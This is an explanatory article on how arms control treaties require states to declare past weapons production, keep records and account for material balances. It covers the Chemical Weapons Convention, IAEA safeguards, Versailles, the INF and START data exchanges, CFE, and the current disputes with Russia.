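# Treaty Duties to Declare Past Weapons Production and Keep the Records for Inspection

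## What is a historical declaration, and why do arms control agreements ask for one?

A historical declaration is a state's formal account, required by an arms control agreement, of weapons, weapons materials or production sites that it had or made in the past. The standard example comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons. Under the OPCW's *Article III*, the Convention's clause on declarations, a state that joins has 30 days to declare its present stock, and it must also report any chemical weapons factory it has had at any time since 1 January 1946. Staff of the OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, check what states declare. The date from which a state must account for its past is called the start date. Many other agreements have no start date and ask only for a list of what exists when the agreement begins.

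Arms control agreements ask for an account of past production because inspectors cannot verify a limit just by counting the weapons a country shows them. Suppose a treaty allows a country 100 artillery shells of some kind, and the country shows inspectors 100 shells in a depot. The inspectors now know that the country has at least 100. Whether it has more depends on how many its factories made before the treaty and what happened to the ones that are not in the depot. A ban on new production does not help much either. A camera at the factory gate can show that no shells have left since it was installed, but it cannot show where shells made ten years earlier went.

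Carlson, Fuller and colleagues (2014) make the same point about nuclear disarmament in *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*. Inspectors would have to follow warheads through assembly, deployment, storage and dismantlement, which the researchers consider extremely difficult without detailed records of a state's total stock. Such records take time to build, and in 2014 states had no agreed way of recording, sharing or verifying them.

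### Listing, accounting and keeping

In *Verifying the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons*, Carlson describes existing verification systems as relying on a treaty, declarations and inspections. The word "declaration" covers more than one duty, and it is easy to confuse three that a state may have: listing what it holds now, accounting for what it made before, and keeping records that inspectors can read later.

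The most common declaration is a list of present holdings. The START treaties limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Under them, the two sides exchanged data on those forces, notified each other of changes and sent inspectors to check the data against what was on the bases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), both countries collected most of the information they needed with their own satellites, radars and electronic surveillance. That helps to explain why they relied so little on declarations of past activity. A long-range missile needs a launcher, a crew and test flights, and a rival has a fair chance of seeing some of these. A gas shell is easier to hide because it can be stored in a shed.

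Past production is harder for everyone to account for, because the evidence is in old ledgers and the memories of retired staff. A government may honestly not know what it produced.

The duty to keep records means writing things down now and preserving them so that an inspector can test a claim years later. The clearest case is nuclear safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) distinguishes two sets of records at each facility. Accounting records give the quantity of each nuclear material, its location and every change to it. Operating records describe what the plant did. For a reactor, they include the heat it produced over a given period, which an inspector can use to work out how much plutonium it made. The inspector can therefore compare two sets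 of records that were kept for different purposes and should agree.

A state can owe one of these duties without the others. Article III of the Convention requires a list and an account of the past, but no clause in it obliges a state to keep the supporting documents. Without documents, inspectors have only the state's word for its account. If a state provides documents but no account, inspectors must work out the totals themselves, and no one has a signed statement to hold the state to. Such a statement matters legally because leaving something out of it can be a breach. In July 1991, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, the IAEA's Board of Governors condemned Iraq for breaching its safeguards agreement by failing to report all its nuclear material.

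### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it omits nothing it should contain. If a state holds 1,000 shells and declares only 400 of them, giving the right address for each, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct by visiting the listed sites and counting what is there, which is a finite job. To check whether it is complete, they have to look for undeclared sites anywhere in the country. Finding one hidden depot would prove the declaration incomplete, but they can't prove it complete however many empty buildings they search.

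For about twenty years the IAEA mostly checked declared material at declared sites, while Iraq ran a secret programme elsewhere. In 1993 the agency began a reform, Programme 93+2, to improve its ability to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Where a state has accepted the additional agreement, the IAEA may conclude that all of that state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It bases this conclusion on having found "no indications" of undeclared material or activities, and concedes that absolute assurance is not possible.

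The main technical reason for asking a country about its past weapons production is that inspectors can't search the whole country, but they can ask for figures that should be consistent with each other.

### The material balance

A material balance is the check that past production plus receipts, minus use, losses and transfers, equals the stock found today. The gap between the stock that the records imply and the stock that inspectors measure is the inventory difference. Nuclear inspectors call it "material unaccounted for", or MUF, and the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the usual equation:

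MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the stock actually found at the end.

A hypothetical country starts with no shells, makes 1,000, fires 600 and destroys 250. Its records imply a stock of 150, but inspectors find 100.

(0 + 1,000 − 850) − 100 = 50

Some gap is normal for liquids and powders, because no measurement is exact. For countable items, the gap should be zero, and any other figure is a sign of a problem that needs investigation.

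The 50 unaccounted-for shells could have several innocent explanations. A gun crew may have fired them during a retreat without recording it, or a demolition team may have blown up 300 and logged 250. The factory's total may have included 50 duds that went straight back for scrap, or a clerk may have copied a line twice. An accident may have destroyed the shells. Theft would clear the government of lying but leave the shells in someone else's hands. The guilty explanations are that the government hid them as a reserve, passed them to an ally, or kept them as patterns for restarting production.

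The arithmetic cannot show which explanation is right, but it can show whether the gap is too large to be a record-keeping error. Suppose that the production total and today's count are exact, while the firing and destruction logs are each accurate only to within 10 percent. The firing figure may then be off by 60 and the destruction figure by 25. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of 60² + 25², which is 65. The gap of 50 is smaller than that, so ordinary bad bookkeeping would account for it. If both logs are accurate to within 1 percent, the combined error is 6.5. The gap is nearly eight times as large, so bookkeeping no longer explains it. The IAEA tests nuclear material balances in much the same way, by comparing the difference with its estimated uncertainty. The significance of the 50 shells therefore depends on how accurately people kept the logs, long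 before any treaty existed. The shells are only 5 percent of what the country made, but if they still exist, they would raise its present stock by half.

A state that cheats competently leaves no gap. The IAEA's glossary lists methods of concealment, including overstating what left the inventory and understating what came in. The invented country could hide 50 shells by reporting 300 destroyed instead of 250, or 950 made instead of 1,000, and either way the balance would close at zero. It could also set out dummies, or borrow 50 shells from another depot on the day of the count. So neither a gap nor a closed balance proves whether a state has cheated.

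The check works only when the figures come from separate sources. A state that declares a false destruction total has to make it agree with the demolition unit's diary, the explosives the unit drew from store and the freight notes of the railway that carried the shells. Each additional record the state has had to keep is another it would have to forge. The duty to account for the past therefore depends heavily on the duty to keep records, and an agreement that imposes only the duty to account leaves inspectors in a weak position.

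Some doubt nearly always remains, and the Congressional Research Service describes deciding whether it matters as more a political than a technical process. The United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. Fifty ordinary shells would hardly be militarily significant. The tolerance for plutonium is far smaller, because the IAEA treats about 8 kilograms as the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

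### An early precedent: Germany after 1919

The victors of the First World War ran into most of these difficulties in Germany. Article 172 of the Treaty of Versailles gave the German government three months to disclose "the nature and mode of manufacture" of all the explosives and toxic substances that it had used in the war or prepared for use in it. The text is in the US State Department's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)*. This historical declaration covered know-how but not quantities. For quantities, the Allies relied on notifications of stocks and factories and on control commissions, whose powers appear in the US State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*. The commissions could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, and the German government had to hand over any documents they thought necessary. None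 of these articles required Germany to keep the documents.

The commission for the army never got a reliable starting figure. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, explains that Germany demobilised and disposed of weapons before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors could not carry out a baseline inspection, an early visit that compares a first declaration with what is on site, and the two sides then quarrelled over how much Germany had already destroyed. After 33,381 control visits the Allies still had no accurate data on German holdings. The two sides also disputed the records. In February 1922 a member of the British parliament asked about two rooms of papers at the Spandau arsenal, which reportedly set out Germany's armament at the Armistice and which the Germans had declared lost or non-existent. He had heard that Allied officers found the papers, then came back the next day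 to find the rooms cleared. According to Hansard (1922), the record of parliamentary debates, the minister could neither confirm nor deny this. He did confirm that the commission had discovered 343 complete howitzers, when the treaty allowed the German army 84 of that class. In 1925 a report by the commission accused Germany of secretly holding surplus arms, according to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925). Even so, Germany gave up millions of weapons, and a general inspection in the mid-1920s found that it had met the disarmament terms in 95 percent of cases.

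### The agreements compared

The table lists the main agreements. Syria and Iran have no rows of their own because Syria's case falls under the Chemical Weapons Convention and Iran's under its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. An agreement that sets no start date for declarations can still cover past activities. In November 2003, for example, the IAEA's Board asked the agency's head to confirm that Iran's information on its past and present nuclear activities was correct and complete.

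| Agreement | Start date | What the state declares | Who checks | Must it keep records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Versailles (1919) | None by calendar; Article 172 covers the war | How it made explosives and toxic substances; where its arms stocks and factories are | Inter-Allied commissions of control | No duty in the control articles, but it must hand over documents on request |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA (from the 1970s) | None; the first report covers material present when the agreement takes effect | All nuclear material in peaceful activities, and nuclear facilities | IAEA | Yes: accounting and operating records at each facility |
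| INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987) | None | Missiles and launchers that it holds | The United States and the Soviet Union, each checking the other | No duty to keep production records |
| START (1991) and New START (2010) | None | Long-range nuclear forces that it holds, and changes to them | The United States and Russia, each checking the other | No duty to keep production records; the two sides exchange some flight-test data |
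| UN Security Council Resolution 687, the ceasefire terms for Iraq (1991) | None | Chemical and biological weapons, nuclear items and ballistic missiles | A UN Special Commission and the IAEA | No duty in the resolution itself |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 1 January 1946 for production sites and transfers | Present stocks; past production sites, transfers and development sites | OPCW | No duty in Article III |

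## What must a state declare about its past under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

A state must submit its declarations within 30 days of the Chemical Weapons Convention taking effect for it. For the founding members, the Convention took effect on 29 April 1997, according to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024), so their declarations were due on 29 May. A month is very little time to reconstruct half a century of weapons work, but governments had warning. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) already contained the declaration clause, with its start date of 1 January 1946, so a ministry that began searching its archives in August 1992 had more than four years. Verifying a declaration can take far longer than preparing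 it. Syria joined in September 2013, and its declaration was still being verified in February 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

### The contents of the declaration

Article III requires declarations on five subjects: chemical weapons, old and abandoned chemical weapons, production facilities, development sites such as laboratories, and riot control agents. Much of this information concerns the present. For example, a state that has chemical weapons must give their exact locations, total quantity and a detailed inventory.

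The Verification Annex, the Convention's technical supplement, sets how detailed the inventory must be. Under the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the state must name each depot, give its coordinates and supply a site diagram that marks the bunkers. It must list every chemical with its total weight, and every type of shell, bomb or container with its calibre, the number of items and the nominal weight of chemical in each. It must also list empty munitions and the chemical they were meant to carry.

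A state must declare the chemicals in its weapons even if they are new. The 1992 draft defined a chemical weapon by purpose. The definition covered any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for one, unless the state intended it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and held a type and quantity that fit that use. A state whose weapons contain a chemical on none of the Convention's lists must therefore report the chemical, its toxicity, and any other information the OPCW needs to place it on a list.

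The 1946 start date applies to transfers, factories and development sites. A state must declare any chemical weapons it has sent or received since then if the amount exceeded one tonne of a given chemical in a year. It must give the other country's name, the dates and, as precisely as possible, the weapons' current location. A state that shipped 900 kilograms of mustard gas to an ally every year from 1950 to 1969 would have sent 18 tonnes in total but would not have to declare any of it. For larger shipments, the supplier and the recipient must both make declarations, so the OPCW can compare them if both countries have joined the convention.

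A state has to declare less about its development sites. It must give the location, nature and general scope of activities of any establishment, including test ranges, that it has designed, built or used since 1946 "primarily" for developing chemical weapons. It doesn't have to report which chemicals the scientists made there, or how much. The clause doesn't cover laboratories that did weapons work only as a sideline.

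### The file on each factory

States must give their fullest account of the past for factories. The 1992 draft defines a production facility as any equipment, and any building that houses it, that a state designed, built or used since 1 January 1946 for the last stage of making a chemical weapon agent or for filling agent into munitions. A plant designed for either purpose counts even if it never ran. The definition excludes plants that could make less than one tonne. It also excludes plants where the agent is only an unavoidable by-product and makes up no more than 3 percent of output, if the plant is open to inspection in other ways.

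For each facility, under the rules in the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, the state reports:

- the names of the facility, of its owners and of the companies that have operated it since 1946;
- its address, down to the building number;
- when construction finished, and when later changes significantly altered the production process;
- each agent made there, by its scientific name, with the amount in tonnes and the dates on which production began and ended;
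- how much of each agent the plant could make in a year;
- when it last produced, and whether the state has since destroyed it (when and how) or turned it over to other work.

If the plant still stands, the state adds a site diagram, a diagram of the production process and an inventory of buildings, specialised equipment and spare parts. The state must also declare a factory that a government demolished in 1955.

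Inspectors can check the entries in a file against one another. Suppose a state declares a plant with a capacity of 200 tonnes a year, which ran from the start of 1952 to the end of 1959. The plant cannot have made more than 1,600 tonnes. If the state reports 1,500 tonnes, the plant ran at nearly full capacity for eight years. If it reports 300, inspectors will want to know why a government built a plant of that size and left more than four-fifths of its capacity unused. Inspectors can also use the list of operating companies to work out whose purchase ledgers to ask for.

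Even with perfect files, inspectors can't calculate a material balance. They can get the production figure from the factory files and the current stock from the inventory, but the state doesn't have to declare how much its army fired, tested, burned or threw away before it joined the Convention, or how much it already had on 1 January 1946. If a state made 5,000 tonnes of one agent, transferred 400 and now holds 3,000, Article III doesn't require it to explain the other 1,600 tonnes. The gap is wider for munitions, because the state must declare which types a filling plant filled and the weight of agent in each, but not how many.

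Leaving these figures out makes sense if the aim is to find and destroy the weapons that still exist, since a shell fired in 1950 no longer threatens anyone. But the omission makes hidden stocks harder to find, because a government can attribute missing tonnes to a past disposal that it never had to record.

### Lost papers and buried shells

The Convention also allows for missing records. For transfers of weapons or production equipment between 1 January 1946 and 1 January 1970, a state that lacks some of the details must declare whatever information it still has and explain why it cannot give the rest. This allowance does not cover later transfers, although a state has to report the current location of equipment only "if known".

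No such allowance covers factory records. On a strict reading, a state must report how many tonnes a plant made in 1948 just as it must for 1988, even if no one kept the records. A government without them will presumably give an estimate and label it as one, but the annex has no procedure for that.

Buried and sea-dumped weapons get a broader exemption. In the OPCW's text of Article III, a state may choose not to declare chemical weapons that it buried on its territory before 1 January 1977, as long as they stay buried, or weapons that anyone dumped at sea before 1 January 1985. If the state digs up buried weapons, it has to declare them. The annex prohibits states from destroying chemical weapons by dumping them in water, burying them on land or burning them in open pits.

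Old weapons outside this exemption are subject to less strict rules than modern ones. The 1992 draft counts a weapon as old if it was made before 1925, or if it was made between 1925 and 1946 and has decayed too far to use. For pre-1925 weapons, a state submits "all available relevant information", including location, type, quantity and condition "to the extent possible". If it discovers such weapons later, it has 180 days to report them. When one country has abandoned weapons in another, both must report what they know, and OPCW inspectors may determine for themselves who abandoned them.

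Without these allowances, honest governments would have been in breach of the Convention on day 30 because long-dead officials had kept poor records, and others would have been tempted to invent figures. But the allowances also give a dishonest government a ready excuse. For transfers, the state must at least give an explanation, which others can probe. If a ministry blames a fire in its archive, there ought to be a fire brigade report or a newspaper story. For buried and dumped weapons, the state doesn't have to give an explanation, a location or a weight. The country with 1,600 tonnes missing may claim that its navy sank them in deep water in 1962, and nothing in Article III obliges it to show where.

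### The plants that supplied the ingredients

The Convention sorts the chemicals that inspectors monitor into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 is the strictest, and a state may hold its chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and never more than one tonne in total. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that ordinary industry also makes and uses, so companies may keep producing them, and their governments report the larger plants.

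Part VII of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also requires a state to declare, within the same 30 days, every site that has made a Schedule 2 chemical for chemical weapons at any time since 1 January 1946. Part VIII, in the OPCW's edition of the Convention, extends this duty to Schedule 3 chemicals. There is no minimum quantity. The state must give the production dates, the amount made, the plant's trade name for the chemical and, if known, where the plant delivered it and what the recipient made from it.

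The delivery entry links one plant's file to another's. If an ingredient plant sent 1,000 tonnes to a weapons factory, and each tonne yields at most 1.3 tonnes of agent, the factory could have made up to 1,300 tonnes. If the state declares 600 tonnes, the process wasted more than half of the ingredient, some of the ingredient went elsewhere, or the declaration omits some of the agent. The supplier may well have been a commercial firm with its own accounts, which a defence ministry would find harder to rewrite than its own records. Other member states can ask the OPCW for these entries, and one of those states may have information that contradicts them.

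But inspectors can rarely check this on site, because routine visits depend on what a plant makes today. A plant that supplied a nerve gas programme until 1970 and then switched to fertiliser appears in the declaration, but its past work does not make it subject to routine visits.

| What the state declares | How far back | If details are missing | Routine inspection | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
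| Weapons held | Present stock | No general allowance | Promptly after the declaration, then until destruction | Inspectors may see what they consider relevant |
| Transfers of weapons | 1946, above 1 tonne per chemical per year | For 1946–1970, whatever survives, with reasons | None of its own | None of its own |
| Production facilities | 1946 | No general allowance | Between day 90 and day 120, then up to four times a year | Inspectors may see what they consider relevant |
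| Transfers of production equipment | 1946 | For 1946–1970, whatever survives, with reasons | None of its own | None of its own |
| Development sites | 1946 | No general allowance | None of its own | None of its own |
| Plants that made Schedule 2 chemicals for weapons | 1946 | Destination and end product only "if known" | Only if output in the last three years or planned for the next passes a threshold | Access "as appropriate" |
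| Plants that made Schedule 3 chemicals for weapons | 1946 | Destination and end product only "if known" | Only if output last year or planned for next year exceeds 200 tonnes | Only if inspectors and state agree |

### What the inspectors check

Inspectors go to the weapons depots first, promptly after a declaration arrives. They check the identity and quantity of the chemicals, count the munitions by type, and attach seals that will show whether anyone has removed stock. They inspect each production facility between 90 and 120 days after the Convention takes effect for the state. For the founding members, this was between 28 July and 27 August 1997.

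This first visit to a factory is a baseline inspection, and the annex lists six purposes for it. Inspectors confirm that production has stopped and that the plant is inactive. They learn what the state did to stop production, install temporary seals, and check the inventory of buildings and specialised equipment. They also collect the information they need to plan later inspections, and begin talks on an agreement on how to conduct them.

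All six purposes concern the plant as it stands on the day of the inspection, so none covers checking whether it made 1,500 tonnes between 1952 and 1959. However, a more general rule elsewhere in the annex describes the first inspection of a declared facility as a means "to verify information provided", which gives a team grounds to ask about the 1950s. If the plant has been demolished by then, the team will have little else to rely on.

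Part II of the annex gives inspectors their powers to investigate the history, and it covers all inspections unless a later part has a special rule. Inspectors may read any documents and records they consider relevant. They may interview anyone who works at the site, but only with the state's representatives in the room, and those representatives may object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the state in writing. The team can note a refusal in its report, which is confidential. If doubts remain, the OPCW's Director-General asks the state to clear them up. If that fails, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council, the body of member states that takes up such cases.

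Inspectors have a right to read records, but they can read only those that survive. Part V does not oblige a state to keep the ledgers behind its tonnage figures, and a plant manager may truthfully answer that the company threw them out in 1975. From the first visit onwards, the inspectors create their own record. The team and the state each keep a copy of every photograph, and the OPCW may leave a sealed container of photographs and plans at the site to consult on later visits.

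Inspectors can best check a declared stock while the state destroys it. They verify each shipment that reaches the destruction plant, monitor the type and quantity going into the process, and may tag individual shells for sampling. These checks would reveal a shortage if the state had declared shells that did not exist, but they would miss hidden shells, which would never reach the plant. The UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, credits the OPCW with overseeing the destruction of "the world's declared chemical-weapons stockpiles". This large achievement covers only the stocks that states declared.

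### The dispute with Russia

In the same speech, Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the Convention. It accused Russian operatives of using Novichok, a type of nerve agent, on British soil in 2018, in an attack that led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. It also said that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with an agent of the same family in 2020. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the US State Department had certified Russia in breach of the Convention over the 2018 attack, for using a military-grade nerve agent in an attempted assassination.

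These accusations of use do not by themselves show that Russia's declaration was false. If the British account is right, Russia had some of the agent in 2018, but it could have come from several sources. It might have been left over from an old stock that Russia never declared, in which case the original declaration was false. Russian chemists might have made it after Russia joined, which would break the ban on production but would not make the original declaration false. Or it might have come from the small quantities that a state may keep for research into protection, in which case using it as a weapon would be a breach but having it would not.

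The rules on development sites also matter because a new agent has to come from a laboratory. If Soviet scientists worked on one at an institute devoted mainly to chemical weapons, Russia had to declare the institute's location and the general scope of its work to the OPCW, even if none of the agent remained when Russia joined the convention. But a plant too small to make a tonne of agent doesn't count as a production facility, and an assassination takes far less than a tonne. The OPCW might then have no factory declaration to compare with the laboratory's, and it doesn't routinely inspect development sites, so its ordinary procedures offer little chance of detecting an incomplete or false declaration. A member state that wanted to force the matter would have to request a challenge inspection, which allows a visit to any place it names in another member's territory.

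Russia rejects the accusations. At the November 2026 conference, its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, called them "absolutely groundless and unsubstantiated" and accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. Earlier in the year, in TASS's *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*, he had complained that Western governments relied on "allegedly classified information". He has a point to the extent that a government citing secret intelligence is asking others to take its word. The objection carries less weight against the separate charge that Russian troops use riot control agents in Ukraine. That charge rests on a Ukrainian national report, and Britain told the conference that OPCW staff had found the report's methods met their standards.

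### The same duty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ and toxin weapons, but it has no equivalent of the OPCW. Its members file returns known as confidence-building measures, in which they are politically but not legally committed to report any past offensive programme. The Soviet Union joined in 1975 but still ran an offensive programme, which President Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992.

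According to the U.S. State Department (2025), Russia's returns since then have been "incomplete and misleading". The department reports that Russia acknowledges the Soviet programme only in part and has supplied no evidence that it shut down or dismantled key parts of it. Year after year, Russia reports "nothing new to declare" about its research into defence against germ weapons. It has never disclosed any of its defence ministry's sites in a return, although one of them, at Sergiyev Posad, was the Soviet centre for turning viruses into weapons and underwent expensive renovation in 2024. Russia has also made it a crime to disclose information about the old programme, so retired scientists are no longer available as sources.

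The United States finds Russia in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it bases this finding on the ban itself and on the duty to destroy or convert what the Soviet Union had, using Russia's poor declarations only as evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, failing to declare a factory would itself breach Article III, and inspectors at the declared sites would have a right to ask for the files. The American judgement on Russia's germ weapons comes from a rival government relying partly on unpublished information, and no inspectorate could go to Sergiyev Posad to confirm or refute it.

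## What did the INF and START data exchanges reveal, and what did they leave out?

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and START, signed in 1991, cut the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. Under each treaty, the two governments exchanged lists of the missiles they held on a given date and the places where they kept them, but neither had to provide a history of its missile production. For example, a government that had built 1,000 missiles of one type and had 650 left needed to declare only the 650.

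The other side wanted the first figure too, so that it could ask what had become of the missing 350. US intelligence had to estimate Soviet production from outside. According to the Congressional Research Service, US intelligence used satellites and other surveillance to watch the missile plants and estimate how many missiles joined the force. But satellites could not watch a plant all the time, and the plants were so busy that analysts had trouble telling which vehicles carried treaty-limited missiles. Analysts could take a production estimate, subtract the missiles fired in tests or scrapped, and compare the result with the Soviet list. This is a material balance in which the inspecting side has to supply the production figure itself.

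### How the two sides tracked a missile

The exchanges became more detailed with each treaty. SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range weapons, included only a table of numbers. The INF Treaty's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987) gives figures for each base as of 1 November 1987. The entry for Postavy, in what is now Belarus, gives the base's coordinates to the second of arc and lists nine SS-20 missiles, nine launchers, nine launch canisters and nine fixed structures for the launchers. Each base also had a site diagram.

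The State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* sets out the rules for these diagrams. Within 30 days of signature, each side had to supply a scale drawing of every site open to inspection, showing its boundary and its road and rail exits. The drawing had to include every building intended for the declared weapons and large enough to hold them, unless its entrance was too small for the weapons to pass through. Inspectors therefore knew which buildings on a base to open. The two sides also exchanged photographs of each type of missile beside a measuring rod marked in half-metre bands, so that inspectors could recognise the missiles. Neither side could publish the other's diagrams without its agreement.

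Under START, baseline inspections took place between 45 and 165 days after the treaty took effect, with one visit to each declared site. After that, the two sides sent each other regular updates, and each could make up to 15 visits a year to check them or to look for secret assembly at a few named plants. Both sides also reported changes as they happened. Thomson (1992), in *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification*, counts 82 types of notification. For example, a side moving a mobile missile to another base had to give notice at least 24 hours before the missile left and again within 48 hours of its arrival.

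Mobile missiles needed the closest tracking because a truck can take them almost anywhere. START gave each one a serial number, which the treaty called a unique identifier. If a base listed missiles 101 to 109 and an inspector found one numbered 140, either the list was wrong or the missile should not have been there. To bring a hidden missile into service, a government would have to copy the number of a listed one and keep inspectors from ever seeing both.

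Under the State Department's *START Treaty*, a new missile was recorded and counted from the moment it first left its plant. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk assembled the SS-25, a single-warhead mobile missile, and American monitors stationed permanently outside counted what came out. The Soviet Union had the same right at a plant in Promontory, Utah, which made the first stage of the American Peacekeeper missile. The United States never put the Peacekeeper on mobile launchers, but it classed the missile as mobile to bring one of its own plants under the monitoring rule and so persuade the Soviet Union to accept monitors.

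Counting missiles as they left the factory could not correct an error in the initial declaration. Suppose a country declares 300 mobile missiles and hides another 40. If monitors then count 100 more leaving the factory and the country destroys 60, the records show 340 missiles when the country has 380. Every later total would also be 40 too low. The United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before START and, according to the Congressional Research Service, worried that it had such a hidden reserve. The worry faded because by 2011 any missile hidden before START would have been ageing and probably poorly maintained.

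### The argument over 650 SS-20s

The SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads, was the main reason for the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union declared 650 of them. The base-by-base lists add up to 405 at 48 operating bases, so the other 245 were away from those bases, in storage or elsewhere.

Some American analysts thought 650 was far too low. *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms*, in the Los Angeles Times, cites sources saying that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) put the total at about 1,000, while the CIA's estimates were lower and closer to the Soviet figure. A press clipping in the CIA's files, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, puts the DIA's estimate of the possible excess at up to 300 missiles. Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican opponent of the treaty, argued in the Los Angeles Times (1988) that if US intelligence was right, the Soviet Union was already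 in violation and probably meant to cheat on a massive scale. He asked why the DIA kept to its estimate when the State Department and the CIA accepted the Soviet number.

The CIA's director, William Webster, confirmed that Helms's material was substantively accurate. According to The Press' *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin* (1988), he added that the data alone could not settle whether the United States could monitor the treaty. The agency prepared papers for a Senate hearing that February, but the declassified version of the CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988) has whole pages removed and contains no estimate, so outsiders still can't use it to check either agency's calculations.

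Two agencies watching the same factories could have reached estimates 350 missiles apart through small, repeated errors. The Soviet Union was deploying SS-20s by the late 1970s, so by the end of 1987 its plants had been making them for about ten years. A gap of 350 missiles over that time is 35 a year, or about three a month. An analyst could produce the whole difference by mistaking three other loads a month for SS-20s or by missing three real ones, so the dispute does not show that anyone at either agency was careless or dishonest.

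Estimates of missiles at the bases were much closer to the declared numbers. Shortly before the signing, the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, an independent reference work on nuclear forces, put the number of operational SS-20s at 441, 36 more than the Soviet Union declared at its bases. Stored missiles were harder to count. The same work put the number of Soviet shorter-range missiles the treaty would remove at 160, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* put it at 130 to 140. The Soviet Union declared 926, including 539 that were not deployed. The outside figures look more like counts of launchers, and the Soviet Union declared 197 deployed launchers.

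American negotiators had a similar surprise in November 1987. *Soviet Warheads Data Incomplete, U.S. Feels* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reports that Soviet officials told them the treaty would remove more than 2,900 Soviet warheads, almost six times the American total. The United States had expected a ratio of about four to one from its intelligence on deployed missiles, and the Soviet total apparently included spares. The United States therefore learned of weapons that its satellite counts of deployed missiles had left out. This is some evidence of Soviet honesty, since a government trying to hide its reserves would have had little reason to declare hundreds of them. But it is weak evidence about the SS-20, because a careful cheat would declare some spares to make the rest of the list believable.

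The Soviet Union destroyed its declared SS-20s in front of American inspectors, the last of 654 in May 1991 (Harahan 2019, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*). That total was four more than on the 1987 list, possibly because some missiles were finished or reclassified after the count date, and about 300 fewer than the DIA had estimated. As with chemical stockpiles, watching the destruction proved that the declared missiles existed but not that there were no others.

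The treaty's supporters had a better answer to Helms than the count. Because the INF Treaty banned the whole class of missile, finding a single SS-20 after the deadline for destroying them would reveal a violation, however many there had been. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that he had high but not perfect confidence that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without some sign of it. His claim was about deployment and did not depend on whether the stored total was 650 or 1,000. A few dozen missiles in a warehouse could still have escaped notice, although their crews could not have trained with them in the open.

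### Weapons that no list covered

An accurate list can still omit weapons that matter, because the treaty determines which countries' weapons and which locations it covers. Under the INF Treaty, each government listed its own missiles, so missiles belonging to an ally were not listed.

Both alliances had missiles that the INF data exchange did not list. West Germany owned 72 Pershing 1A missiles, whose warheads were under American control. Bernard Rogers, a former NATO commander, recounts in an article in the CIA file that the alliance wanted third countries' missiles kept out of the agreement. The West German missiles were publicly known, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised in August 1987 to destroy them once the two superpowers had carried out their agreement.

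During the INF negotiations, the Soviet Union agreed to give up its newly deployed SS-23 missile, which it called the Oka (National Security Archive 2019). The United States believed the treaty would remove the SS-23 from Europe. After the treaty took effect, the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s too. The Soviet government said it had handed them over before the treaty. If so, the missiles were not Soviet on the date of the count, and leaving them out did not make the Soviet list false.

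A duty to declare past transfers, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would have exposed the problem. The INF data did not list past transfers, and nothing in the data would have led a reader to look in East Germany.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) shows how a state can move or reassign weapons before anyone counts them. The treaty limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Before signing it, the Soviet Union moved large quantities of equipment east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It also reassigned some army units to other services, including the navy's coastal defence forces, and argued that their weapons did not count. Other members objected strongly to the reassignment, and the Soviet government eventually agreed to account for the weapons in those units.

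Suppose an army has 1,000 tanks in the treaty zone. It sends 400 beyond the Urals, transfers 100 to the navy and declares the remaining 500. Inspectors who visit every declared base find all 500. Moving the 400 broke no rule, because the treaty did not yet exist. Only a record of where the tanks had been in earlier years would show what had happened, and the treaty did not require one. Germany had made similar use of the time before the peace treaty that followed the 1918 armistice.

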